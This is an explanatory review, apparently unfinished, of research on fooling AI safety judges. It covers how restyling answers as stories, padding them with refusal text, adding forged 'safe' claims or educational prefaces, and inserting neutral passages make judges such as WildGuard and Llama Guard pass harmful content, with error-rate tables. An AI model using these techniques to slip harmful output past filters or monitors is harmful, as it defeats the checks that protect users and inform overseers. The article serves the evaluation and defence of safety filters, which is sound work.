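# Attacks on AI safety judges: how harmful text gets classified as safe

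## What a safety judge does and what it means to fool one

A safety judge is a model that reads a request, an answer or some other text and decides whether it is harmful. Most safety judges are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They exist because people cannot read everything that chatbots write. A developer measuring how often a model gives dangerous instructions may need thousands of answers judged, and a company that filters a public chatbot needs every answer judged within seconds.

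Some of these models are dedicated judges, trained only for this task. Anyone can download Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma or the Allen Institute's WildGuard, for example. A general-purpose judge is an ordinary language model, such as GPT-4o, instructed to act as a judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes both types as a function that takes texts and a context (instructions, criteria and perhaps some examples) and returns a score, a label or a ranking. A pointwise judge receives one text at a time, and a pairwise judge compares two. Most safety judges are pointwise. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents such a judge as a function that takes a request and an answer and returns 1 if the answer meets the criteria for harm and 0 otherwise.

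Safety judges make mistakes, as all classifiers do. Some are accidental, but others happen because someone has changed the text around the harmful content so that the judge classifies the whole text as safe.

### Three uses of a judge

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) lists three tasks that depend on safety judges: scoring benchmarks, guiding automated red-teaming and filtering live systems.

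A benchmark is a fixed set of test requests. Researchers send them to a model and use a judge to count the harmful answers. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, sent 264 harmful requests to eight models, first in plain form and then reworded with known attack techniques. A group of judge models labelled each answer as violating or non-violating, and each model's grade is based on its share of violating answers. Human labelling on this scale is rare. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that attack language models to test them. Of these, 39 used a trained classifier and 35 a general-purpose judge, often in combination, while 13 used human annotation.

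Red-teaming means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave, and much of this search is now automated. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which a program sends a prompt to the model under test and a judge labels the answer. If the label is "harmful", the run ends. If not, the program tries another prompt, up to ten times. In one variant, the language model that writes the new prompt also receives the judge's last verdict. A wrong verdict can do more damage here than in a benchmark because it changes what the program does next. The program abandons a prompt that worked if the judge misses a harmful answer, and it stops before finding one if the judge labels a safe answer harmful.

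In a live system, the judge checks what passes between the user and the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter first reads the user's request. It then reads the answer alongside the request, in small batches as the model writes, because an answer that looks harmless alone may look harmful next to the request. Running a large judge on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so a lighter classifier reads all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges (about a tenth, in one version) to a more accurate one. The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic.

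If a safety judge misses harmful text during testing, the test result is wrong or nobody fixes a weakness, while a miss in a live system lets the user see the harmful text.

### From text to verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that many later judges follow in some form. The judge receives a policy, an instruction, the conversation and a required output format, in that order. The policy lists numbered categories of harm and describes what each category forbids and allows. The instruction tells the judge whether to assess the user's messages or the model's. The output format requires the judge to begin with "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", to list the categories that the text violates.

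The score comes from that first word. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before it writes one it assigns a probability to every token it could write. The probability that Llama Guard gives to "unsafe" in first position therefore serves as a measure of how harmful it takes the text to be. *ShieldGemma* (2024), from a team at Google, applies the same idea to a yes-or-no question, namely whether the text violates a stated principle. In its simplest form the score is

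score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" a probability of 0.60, the score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. The full formula has two more constants, one that can flatten the probabilities and one that can pull the score towards one half, but the Google team set both to neutral values in its comparisons. When ShieldGemma assesses an answer, the user's request is only context, so a terrible request followed by a clear refusal should be classified as safe.

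A threshold then turns the score into a decision. ShieldGemma's is 0.5, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation models. The same audit notes that OpenAI's moderation service returns scores for each category of harm without showing the threshold between allowed and forbidden. Operators can choose a threshold to suit their purpose. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes setting it on a separate batch of labelled examples so that the system meets a target for precision or cost. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some systems have two thresholds. The vendor of Jev, a commercial judge tested by Li, Huang and colleagues in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), recommends human review from a probability of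 0.35 and a block from 0.70.

The cutoff for counting an attack as successful can matter as much as the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same set of verdicts, scored from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only the top score counted. With a different judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the rate ranged only from 5.6% to 6.2%, because almost all its scores were at one end of the scale or the other.

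An attacker only has to push a harmful text's score below the threshold; the score doesn't have to get close to 0. If the threshold is 0.5, a text that scores 0.55 needs only a small change, while one that scores 0.99 needs a large one. The judge labels both texts "unsafe", so the verdict alone doesn't show how close a text is to the threshold.

### Jailbreaks and judge attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the target model, the model whose answers the judge assesses, to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A judge attack is a change to the judged text that moves the judge's verdict towards safe but leaves the harmful content in place.

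The condition that the harmful content stays in place is easy to check in an answer, where the dangerous passage is still visible, but harder to check in a request. A sentence added to a request may change what the user is asking for, and a verdict of "safe" may then be correct.

In a live system with an output filter, an attacker must get the target model to comply and the judge to pass the resulting answer. A jailbreak that works on an unprotected model can therefore fail completely on the same model behind a good filter, and an attack that fools only the judge delivers just a harmless refusal. The chance that harm reaches the user is the chance that the target model complies, multiplied by the chance that the judge passes the resulting answer.

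However, those answers are often unusual, because jailbreaks push the target model into odd forms of writing such as stories, templates or encoded text. Maple and colleagues report that such answers are harder for both automated judges and trained annotators to assess than answers to plain requests. A jailbreak can therefore make the judge less accurate even if the attacker did not intend it to. An operator who multiplies the two chances should use the judge's error rate on jailbroken answers, which may be higher than its rate on ordinary ones.

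In a benchmark, the judge counts successful jailbreaks but doesn't block them. An attack that fools the judge therefore causes no harm at the time, but it leaves a jailbreak out of the count.

### Counting the errors

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that a judge calls safe, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it calls harmful. Lowering the threshold reduces the FNR because the judge catches more harmful texts, but it raises the FPR because the judge also flags more harmless ones.

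Measuring either rate requires labels known to be correct, and checking a judge against such labels is called meta-evaluation. The labels normally come from people. Eiras and colleagues used answers labelled by a vote of three annotators. Wan and colleagues relied on one annotator with a written guideline, and they present the result as a reference point rather than as the truth. Their caution is justified because judges use different definitions of harm. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of test requests, checks for an unambiguous instance of the behaviour that the user requested, while Llama Guard 3 checks for text that is unsafe in itself. An obvious joke in reply to a request for fake news can be harmful by one standard and harmless by another, and such a disagreement is not an error by either judge.

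Two further rates measure attacks, and researchers call both "attack success rate". The jailbreak success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the target model is counted as having complied. The judge-attack success rate is the share of harmful texts flagged by a judge in their original form that the same judge passes as safe after someone alters them.

Suppose that a judge reads 100 harmful answers and flags 88. Its FNR is 0.12. Someone then alters all 100 answers, leaving the harmful content where it was, and the judge flags 76. The FNR has risen to 0.24. If no verdict moved the other way, the alteration turned 12 of the 88 flagged answers, so the judge-attack success rate is 12/88, or about 14%. (The two FNRs are real ones, from an experiment by Eiras and colleagues with 50 harmful answers.)

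The proviso about verdicts moving the other way matters because an alteration can also make the judge catch answers it had missed. If it caught three such answers and still ended at 76, it must have lost 15 of the original 88, which is a success rate of 17%. The change in FNR shows the net movement, while the judge-attack success rate shows the share of original detections that the attacker undid.

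Li and colleagues calculate the judge-attack success rate using only texts that the judge flagged when clean, because an attack can't make a judge miss a text it already missed. This is the fair way to measure an attack, but it can make a poor judge look good. Suppose a judge flags only 50 of 100 harmful texts and loses 5 of them under attack. Its judge-attack success rate is 10% and its FNR is 0.55. A second judge that flags 98 and loses 14 has a success rate of 14% and an FNR of 0.16. The second judge is by far the better filter despite its higher attack success rate, so both numbers are needed.

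A judge's verdict can also change by chance. When Li and colleagues sent the same unaltered text to five general-purpose judges again, between 4.0% and 8.6% of the verdicts changed. A measured attack effect of 5% against such a judge may therefore be due to chance alone.

### How a weak judge makes a model look safe

The jailbreak success rate depends on a judge's count, so the judge's errors can make the target model look safer or less safe than it is. Suppose that 40 of 100 jailbreaks really work. A judge with an FNR of 0.02 finds about 39 of them, while a judge with an FNR of 0.90 finds 4. Leaving false positives aside, one report would put the model's jailbreak success rate at 39% and the other at 4%, and a reader of the second would conclude that the developer had done an excellent job. Eiras and colleagues recorded both FNRs in their experiment, the low one for a judge reading unaltered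 answers and the high one for a different judge reading altered ones, and they warn of "a false sense of security". If the judge with the FNR of 0.90 were also the live filter, 36 of the 40 harmful answers would reach users.

False positives push the count the other way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation, which in the terms used here reads

reported share = true share × (1 − FNR) + (1 − true share) × FPR

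The two judges in the example had false positive rates of 0.12 and 0.02. They would wrongly count about 7 and 1 of the 60 failed jailbreaks as successes, respectively, so the reported success rates would still be far apart, at 46% and 5%.

The formula also shows that a judge can report roughly the right success rate while mislabeling many answers, because missed attacks and false alarms offset each other. A close match between two success rates is therefore weak evidence that a judge works. Wan and colleagues had a person label 1,040 answers, of which 48 (4.6%) were successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 58 (5.6%), but it missed 35 of the 48 successful attacks and flagged 45 answers that the annotator had not counted. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 and flagged 6 that the annotator had not counted.

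Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates support a claim about which system is safer only if they are valid measurements of comparable things, and a judge whose error rate differs between systems breaks that condition. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 40 of 100 jailbreaks, but the judge has an FNR of 0.12 on the first model's answers and 0.24 on the second's. The measured success rates will be about 35% and 30%, so the second model will look five points safer because of how it writes. Something similar happened in Wan and colleagues' data. Their annotator found hardly any difference between two Llama models under one attack (4.2% and 5.0%). The HarmBench classifier made the older model look weaker, at 4.4% against 1.9%, while OpenAI's service made it look stronger, at 3.5% against 7.7%. Only the gap measured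 by OpenAI's service was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

In principle a researcher can undo the distortion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes to estimate the judge's error rates on a sample with human labels and to correct the reported figure accordingly. Solving the relation above for the true share gives

true share = (reported share − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

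With a reported share of 0.04, an FNR of 0.90 and no false positives, the corrected share is 0.04/0.10, which recovers the true 40%. This works only if the error rates apply to the texts being judged. If the researcher measured an FNR of 0.02 on ordinary answers, but someone had altered the answers in the actual test, the corrected share is 0.04/0.98, which is still about 4% but looks more reliable because it has been corrected. Even with the right error rates, the estimate is imprecise when the judge is very weak. At an FNR of 0.90, one more flagged answer per hundred raises the estimate from 40% to 50%.

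A judge's error rates depend closely on the texts it is tested on, as the MLCommons benchmark shows. Its judges passed 16.4% of the harmful answers in a human-labelled set and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates held across the benchmark, even a model that never gave a harmful answer would have 37.9% of its answers reported as harmful. The published average under attack is only 18.65%, so the judges must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's own answers than on the labelled ones. The 16.4% rate may not carry over either. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute rates as precise and rely on the ranking of models instead.

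### Who controls the judged text

Attacking a judge requires some influence over what it reads. Three kinds of people, in quite different positions, can have that influence.

Someone who trains or fine-tunes the target model can build the alteration into it, so that every harmful answer comes in a form the judge tends to pass. Eiras and colleagues consider someone who fine-tunes a commercial model through the vendor's own service and wants the result to pass a safety evaluation. A developer who only wants a good score has a similar incentive. Maple and colleagues note that when the judge is public, developers can optimise against it and raise their scores without making their models more robust. MLCommons therefore publishes its scoring rules and measured error rates but withholds the judge models' identities, instructions and thresholds, and it excluded every model that serves as a judge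 from testing.

A user of a live system has less control because they write only the prompt. They have to get the target model both to comply and to phrase its answer in a way that misleads the filter. Eiras and colleagues thought this was very likely feasible for at least some models. *PRP* (Mangaokar and colleagues, 2024) had already done it against the guard models of that time, even without access to them.

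An attacker who writes an email, web page or document that a judge screens has to fool only the judge, because no target model is involved. When a company uses a judge to detect phishing, for instance, the judge reads text that the attacker wrote in full. The attacker can include a forged verdict, which is text claiming that a check has already found the material safe. In the scenario that Li and colleagues set out, the developer who installed the judge controls the rest of its input, so the attacker cannot change the questions, criteria or thresholds.

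Attackers also differ in what they know about the judge. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only whether their text got through, attackers who also know the judge's questions, and attackers who buy access to the same judge and test their wording privately before sending anything. They treat knowing the questions as the realistic default, because the vendor of the main judge in their study publishes its recommended questions in a guide. Private testing is also cheap, since that vendor charges about four US cents per million input tokens.

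## Four open safety judges given restyled and padded answers

Eiras and colleagues, four researchers at the company Dynamo AI, tested how four dedicated safety judges handle answers that have been changed but remain just as harmful. In one experiment, a language model rewrote the answers in a different style that was not meant to deceive the judges. In the other, the researchers added text meant to change the verdict. They presented the results in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

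### The judges and the answers

The judges were HarmBench's classifier (a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters), ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard. The researchers ran the published versions with default settings and a temperature of 0, so each judge should always return the same verdict for the same text.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) had assembled the answers in *JailbreakBench* to compare judges. Of their 300 items, 200 are jailbreak prompts with target models' answers. Three experts labelled these and agreed about 95% of the time. The other 100 are harmless examples from XSTest, a collection of prompts that look harmful but aren't. Of the 300 items, 110 count as harmful. Eiras and colleagues drew 100 at random, half of them harmful, and used the same 100 throughout, so each misclassified answer adds 0.02 to one of the two error rates.

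On the unaltered answers, WildGuard missed 1 of the 50 harmful ones, Llama Guard 3 missed 2, HarmBench's classifier missed 6 and ShieldGemma missed 25. The false positive rates were closer together, at 12% for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, 22% for HarmBench's classifier and 10% for ShieldGemma. Chao and colleagues had obtained similar figures for HarmBench's classifier on all 300 items (a false negative rate of 12.7% and a false positive rate of 26.8%), so the smaller sample doesn't seem unusual.

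The dataset may still be an easy test for these judges. Eiras and colleagues point out that some of the requests come from HarmBench itself, which could favour its classifier, and that the other three judges were released after the dataset. Their developers may have trained them on it or on something very similar. Later results suggest that the low baseline miss rates understate how often the judges fail. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B on 282 unaltered harmful answers from another test set, and they missed 33% and 38% respectively.

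### Answers rewritten in another style

For the style experiment, Eiras and colleagues had Mistral Nemo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, rewrite every answer three times, as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. They told it to keep the meaning, keywords and information. A person who could not see the original labels then labelled the rewritten answers. The new labels matched the original ones for every list and story, and for 99% of the news reports.

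The table gives each judge's FNR, with its FPR in brackets.

| Judge | Unaltered | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.12 (0.22) | 0.14 (0.16) | 0.24 (0.20) | 0.36 (0.14) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.48 (0.10) | 0.52 (0.08) | 0.70 (0.04) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 (0.12) | 0.02 (0.12) | 0.04 (0.16) | 0.02 (0.18) |
| WildGuard | 0.02 (0.12) | 0.02 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.10) | 0.12 (0.06) |

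Bullet points changed each judge's count of missed answers by at most one and slightly raised every judge's overall accuracy. The news style raised the misses of HarmBench's classifier from 6 to 12 and had little effect on the others. The judges did worst on the story style, with HarmBench's classifier missing 18 of the 50 harmful answers, ShieldGemma 35 and WildGuard 6.

Those three judges also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so they were calling more answers of both kinds safe rather than making more errors of both kinds. Llama Guard 3 did the opposite, missing one fewer harmful answer and flagging three more harmless ones. Accuracy alone would hide much of this. For HarmBench's classifier, it fell only from 0.83 to 0.75, although the number of harmful answers it let through tripled.

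A story may be less harmful than the answer it came from. Eiras and colleagues print only one example, an answer about infiltrating a government agency. The story version names the same two general methods but presents them as atmospheric scenes with a sinister stranger. A person asked for a yes-or-no label can reasonably call both versions harmful even if the story is less useful to a criminal. The labels therefore show that the stories were still harmful, but not that they were as harmful as the original answers. Other collections may not produce such near-perfect agreement, since Maple and colleagues report difficulty with narrative answers.

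Even so, a benchmark that relies on HarmBench's classifier may undercount the successes of any jailbreak that asks for fiction.

### Text added to the answer

In the second experiment, the researchers left each answer intact and added text around it. One condition added a short claim, addressed to the judge, that the answer is safe and should receive a safe verdict. Another added a long passage of harmless text after the answer, and the last added harmless text both before and after it.

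The padding contains nothing dangerous, but it reads as a refusal followed by a long explanation of why such requests are risky. A judge given a padded harmful answer therefore gets a dangerous passage next to several paragraphs in which the model appears to decline. If the verdict changes, it is hard to tell whether the amount of added text or its message caused the change.

Again the FPR is in brackets.

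| Judge | Unaltered | Claim of safety | Text after | Text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.12 (0.22) | 0.12 (0.14) | 0.24 (0.08) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.28 (0.08) | 0.90 (0.02) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 (0.12) | 0.06 (0.12) | 0.08 (0.06) | 0.28 (0.04) |
| WildGuard | 0.02 (0.12) | 0.02 (0.12) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |

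The claim of safety, the most obvious trick of the three, failed. It cost Llama Guard 3 one answer and the other judges none.

WildGuard, the best judge at baseline, classified all 50 harmful answers as safe under both kinds of padding. Its FPR fell to zero, so it must have classified the 50 harmless answers as safe too. A benchmark that used WildGuard on answers padded this way could report a jailbreak success rate of 0% no matter how often the jailbreaks worked.

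Padding after the answer made ShieldGemma a better judge. It caught 36 harmful answers instead of 25 and raised one fewer false alarm. With padding on both sides, it caught only 5. The text after the answer was the same in both conditions, so the text in front must have made the difference. Eiras and colleagues did not test text in front on its own, so it isn't clear whether that alone would have had the same effect. HarmBench's classifier did worse with padding only after the answer, which doubled its misses, than with padding on both sides, which didn't change them.

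Llama Guard 3 held up well until padding was added both before and after the answer, which raised its misses from 2 to 14. Its judge-attack success rate was at least 25%, because it now missed at least 12 of the 48 harmful answers it had originally flagged. With the same padding, ShieldGemma missed at least 20 of the 25 it had flagged (80%), and WildGuard missed all 49.

Ranking the judges on the unaltered answers would thus have poorly predicted how they performed under attack. On those answers, HarmBench's classifier had six times as many misses as WildGuard and the most false alarms of the four, yet it was the only judge that padding on both sides did not hurt. Eiras and colleagues find this unsurprising because its developers had checked it for some of these conditions. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared possible classifiers on text that included random harmless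 paragraphs and answers in which the model first refuses and then complies. An answer with a refusal pasted in front closely resembles the second kind.

### Longer padding

HarmBench's classifier stopped being robust when the padding was long enough. Eiras and colleagues had ChatGPT expand the text after the answer to at least 8,000 characters, then tested the classifier at increasing lengths. Its false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.94, at which point it caught only 3 of the 50 harmful answers.

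Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of answers in their benchmark at 512 tokens, roughly 2,000 characters of English. The longest padded answers were therefore several times as long as any the classifier normally receives. This may partly explain the collapse, though the longer text also contained more refusal.

Only HarmBench's classifier went through this test. Eiras and colleagues say it appears to be the most robust of the four under attack, which is true at the shorter lengths in the table. Llama Guard 3 wasn't tested with 8,000 characters of padding, so the two can't be compared at that length.

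### Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge

The researchers also tried the three additions on Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Atla built to evaluate answers of any kind. They gave it a short description of harmful and harmless answers and asked it to reason before answering yes or no. On unaltered answers, it did nearly as well as the best dedicated judges, with an FNR of 0.06 and an FPR of 0.16.

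Under the claim of safety, Selene Mini's FNR and FPR both rose to 0.90. Eiras and colleagues count this as a success for the simplest of their attacks, and it would be one for someone trying to get past a filter, since 45 of the 50 harmful answers got through. But an attack that pushes verdicts towards safe should lower the FPR, which here rose from 0.16. Selene Mini passed most of the harmful answers and flagged most of the harmless ones, so reversing every verdict would have given an accuracy of 0.90, slightly better than the 0.89 it achieved without any attack.

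Eiras and colleagues don't explain the inversion, but it may come from conflicting labels. In the format they gave Selene Mini, an affirmative answer means the text is harmful, whereas the added claim associates an affirmative answer with safety. A judge that could still tell harmful text from harmless text, but used the labels as the claim does, would produce this pattern. Nobody has tested this, though rerunning the experiment with the labels swapped would be enough to do so.

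In a benchmark, the inversion could also make the target model look less safe than it is. If 40 of 100 jailbreaks worked and every answer included the claim, Selene Mini would label about 4 of the real successes and 54 of the failures as successes, for a reported success rate of 58% instead of 40%.

Adding a very long text after the answer raised the FNR to 0.34, and adding text on both sides raised it to 0.42, while the FPR fell to 0.08 and 0.04. Eiras and colleagues conclude that general-purpose judges may be even more vulnerable than dedicated ones, and that this justifies building judges for safety alone. The result for the claim of safety supports this conclusion, but the padding results don't, because the FNR of 0.42, though worse than Llama Guard 3's 0.28, is far better than ShieldGemma's 0.90 or WildGuard's 1.00. One small model is also weak evidence about general-purpose judges as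 a class.

### What 50 harmful answers can establish

WildGuard missed all 50 padded answers, but it might still catch some others. The result is compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 93% upwards, since at 93% a run of 50 misses would still occur about 3% of the time. For practical purposes, even a 93% miss rate is a total failure.

The smaller effects could more easily be due to chance. WildGuard went from 1 miss to 6 under the story style. The reading most favourable to a real effect is that only five verdicts changed, all towards safe. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. On the same assumptions, the figure is about 3% for HarmBench's classifier, whose misses rose from 6 to 12 both with the news style and with text after the answer. The two experiments together contain 24 such comparisons, so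 one result like this by chance would not be surprising. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 12 extra misses by HarmBench's classifier on stories, or the 12 extra misses by Llama Guard 3 with padding on both sides.

In their text, Eiras and colleagues also overstate two of the changes. They write that adding text after the answer raises the false negative rate of HarmBench's classifier by 0.24, but their table shows a rise from 0.12 to 0.24, an increase of 0.12. They give WildGuard's increase on stories as 0.12, but the table shows a rise from 0.02 to 0.12, an increase of 0.10. In both cases they seem to have reported the final rate as the change. They correctly report the largest style effect, a rise of 0.24 for HarmBench's classifier on stories.

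A more serious limit is that the researchers added the extra text themselves. This simulates fairly realistically someone who fine-tunes the target model, but not a user who controls only the prompt. The experiment doesn't measure how often such a user could get the target model to surround a harmful answer with several paragraphs of refusal, so its failure rates are for the judge alone, not a complete system.

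### Rewording and newer judges

Later studies with other judges and larger samples give a mixed picture of how much style matters.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found judges more sensitive to rewording than Eiras and colleagues did. They had a language model paraphrase answers and recorded whether at least one paraphrase changed a judge's verdict. Among answers that a judge had confidently rated unsafe, the verdict changed for 50% with Llama Guard 3 8B, 39% with ShieldGemma 9B and 60% with the 8B version of IBM's Granite Guardian. Among answers confidently rated safe, it changed for fewer than 1%. Rewriting in styles such as legalese, pirate talk and Shakespearean English changed the verdict on 58% of the answers that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently rated unsafe.

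Restyling had barely changed Llama Guard 3's verdicts in the earlier experiment, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Pinneri and Louizos count an answer as flipped if the verdict changes for any of its paraphrases, so an answer with several paraphrases has more chances to flip. They also relied on the same small language model that wrote the paraphrases to check that the meaning had survived. If a paraphrase softened a hateful remark, a milder verdict might have been correct. Eiras and colleagues' human labels are a stronger safeguard against this problem.

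By contrast, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that rewording had only a small effect on judges that monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Its tests include English instructions that were given typos, rewritten in four styles or paraphrased by a person. General-purpose judges changed their verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than in a placebo condition. For two dedicated judges, the increases were 1.8 and 3.5 points, and both were two to three times as sensitive to translation into other languages as to rewording in English.

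These were instructions rather than harmful answers, and making an instruction terse or polite is a much milder change than turning an answer into a story. The results suggest that ordinary differences in English wording are a small problem for many current judges, but they don't show that newer judges would pass Eiras and colleagues' story test.

### Added text and newer judges

The evidence on added text is more consistent. To separate the effect of refusal from that of length, Feng and colleagues inserted a single sentence of refusal into harmful answers and compared the results with those for sentences that did not refuse. They tested nine judges and tried three refusals for each answer. When placed at the start of an answer, at least one refusal changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of all the harmful answers, compared with 0.7% for the control sentences. WildGuard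 had flagged only 67% of the harmful answers before the refusals were added, so the attack undid more than half of its detections.

A single sentence can therefore mislead WildGuard if it is a refusal. The effect was larger still on a second test set, where adding the refusal changed the verdict from harmful to safe for 55% to 59% of the harmful answers, depending on where the sentence was placed. Eiras and colleagues recorded 100% with refusals several paragraphs long. The difference may be due to the longer refusals or to the different answers tested.

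Llama Guard 3 8B was much less sensitive on the first test set, as it had been in the earlier experiment. Adding a refusal to the start of harmful answers changed its verdict to safe for 6.4% of them, and adding it to the end did so for 10.6%. On the second set, the rates were 12.2% and 23.9%. The effect of position differs from the earlier experiment, where Eiras and colleagues saw Llama Guard 3 perform much worse only when text was also added before the answer.

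Newer judges generally did better. The rate for Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard stayed between 2% and 6% at every position in both test sets. Two judges trained on data from Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 project changed 4.9% and 5.6% of verdicts at the start of an answer, hardly more than the 3.6% and 5.3% after control sentences. In the three families that Feng and colleagues tested in two sizes, the smaller version lost on average six to seven points more than the larger one.

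Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, came closer to repeating the original design. They took 300 harmful answers from JailbreakBench's records of attacks, added short fixed texts before or after them, and ran eight judges on the results. They also gave most of the judges the same unaltered answers several times to measure how often the verdicts changed. The eight judges included Llama Guard 4, a successor to the model in the earlier test, but not WildGuard, ShieldGemma or HarmBench's classifier.

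Llama Guard 4 had flagged 277 harmful answers. Adding a one-sentence preface that claimed an educational purpose made it classify 34 of them (12.3%) as safe, and adding a brief refusal before the answer did the same for 8.3%. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with the preface, 11.9% of the answers flipped all three times, so these changes were not chance fluctuations. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, also a dedicated judge, no addition changed more than 1.2% of verdicts, which is less than the 1.5% that changed when it judged identical text again.

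General-purpose judges differed just as much. The brief refusal flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts under one set of instructions but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Zhou and colleagues did not test any vendor's largest models as general-purpose judges. Human annotators examined 100 of the flipped verdicts and confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge. The other ten all involved answers that the benchmark had labelled as refusals but that contained harmful material, so every flip they checked on an answer labelled harmful was a real miss.

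Llama Guard 4 improved in one of these tests, much as ShieldGemma did. With a moral warning added to the end of the answer, it flagged 16 harmful answers it had previously missed and still flagged all those it had caught before. Text added after an answer can evidently make a judge either more or less likely to flag it, so it is hard to predict how a particular addition will affect a judge that hasn't been tested with it.

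Neutral text has a weaker effect, but it is not always negligible. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose OpenAI models by adding harmless Wikipedia passages to harmful requests, as happens when a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. When the judges assessed the requests, the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed most often, at 24%. When the judges assessed answers to the same requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. In a hand-labelled sample of 150 changes, 64% were for the worse.

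One passage caused most of the changed verdicts. Going from one passage to ten raised the rate of changes by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points for most judges that assessed answers, even though ten passages, at 1,000 characters or more each, exceed the 8,000 characters that defeated HarmBench's classifier. The extra passages did make the changes more one-sided. When Llama Guard 4 assessed requests, 55% of the changes were for the worse with one passage and 95% with ten. The steep decline of HarmBench's classifier may therefore be peculiar to that model, or it may depend on padding that contains refusals rather than only neutral text.

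## Apologetic and wordy phrasing when a judge compares two answers

The judges described so far label one text at a time. Developers also ask a judge which of two models' answers to the same request is safer. The language model company Cohere does both. *Command A* (2025), its report on the model of that name, uses "absolute safety" for the rate of unsafe answers and "relative safety" for how safe a model's answers are compared with another model's. Cohere describes relative safety as harder to judge.

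In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant of Cohere tested how well judges compare two answers when one contains an apology or is needlessly wordy.

### Why a small bias matters more in a comparison

When a judge labels a single answer, an added sentence changes the verdict only if it moves the score across the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, two answers have harm scores of 0.95 and 0.93, and an apology lowers a score by 0.05. The judge labels both answers harmful with or without the apology. In a comparison, however, adding the apology to the first answer lowers its score to 0.90, which makes it look safer than the second. The closer the two scores are, the smaller the bias needed to change which answer the judge rates safer.

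This is a simplification, because judges that compare answers don't necessarily compute two scores, but research outside safety fits it. Judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this bias is strongest when the two answers are similar in quality. Comparing answers is not always worse than scoring them one at a time, though. In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), judges did better by comparing on the MT-Bench test set but worse on LLMBar, which includes examples designed to mislead judges.

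### The pairs, the judges and the alterations

Specialist annotators wrote 576 requests about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant collected answers from five models and grouped them into 2,303 pairs. People trained in safety annotation then marked the safer answer in each pair. Half the pairs are about child sexual abuse material, so the overall averages depend heavily on that topic.

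All 11 judges were general-purpose models from 2023 or 2024, and they included at least one larger and one smaller model from each of five families (Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral). Each judge could choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie.

The researchers put the same short apology in front of every answer. They also had Command R rewrite each answer in more words without adding information, then checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Other tests added fake sources, added a closing offer of further help, or swapped the order of the two answers.

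The apology sentence also declines the request, so it is a brief refusal, much like the ones Feng and colleagues later inserted to test labelling judges. Its effect therefore can't be attributed to politeness alone.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran two tests. In the first, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy of itself, and the correct verdict was a tie. In the second, the judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how much the win rate changed when they altered all of one model's answers. For every alteration except swapping the order of the answers, they ran both orders and averaged the results.

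### Repeat runs and agreement with people

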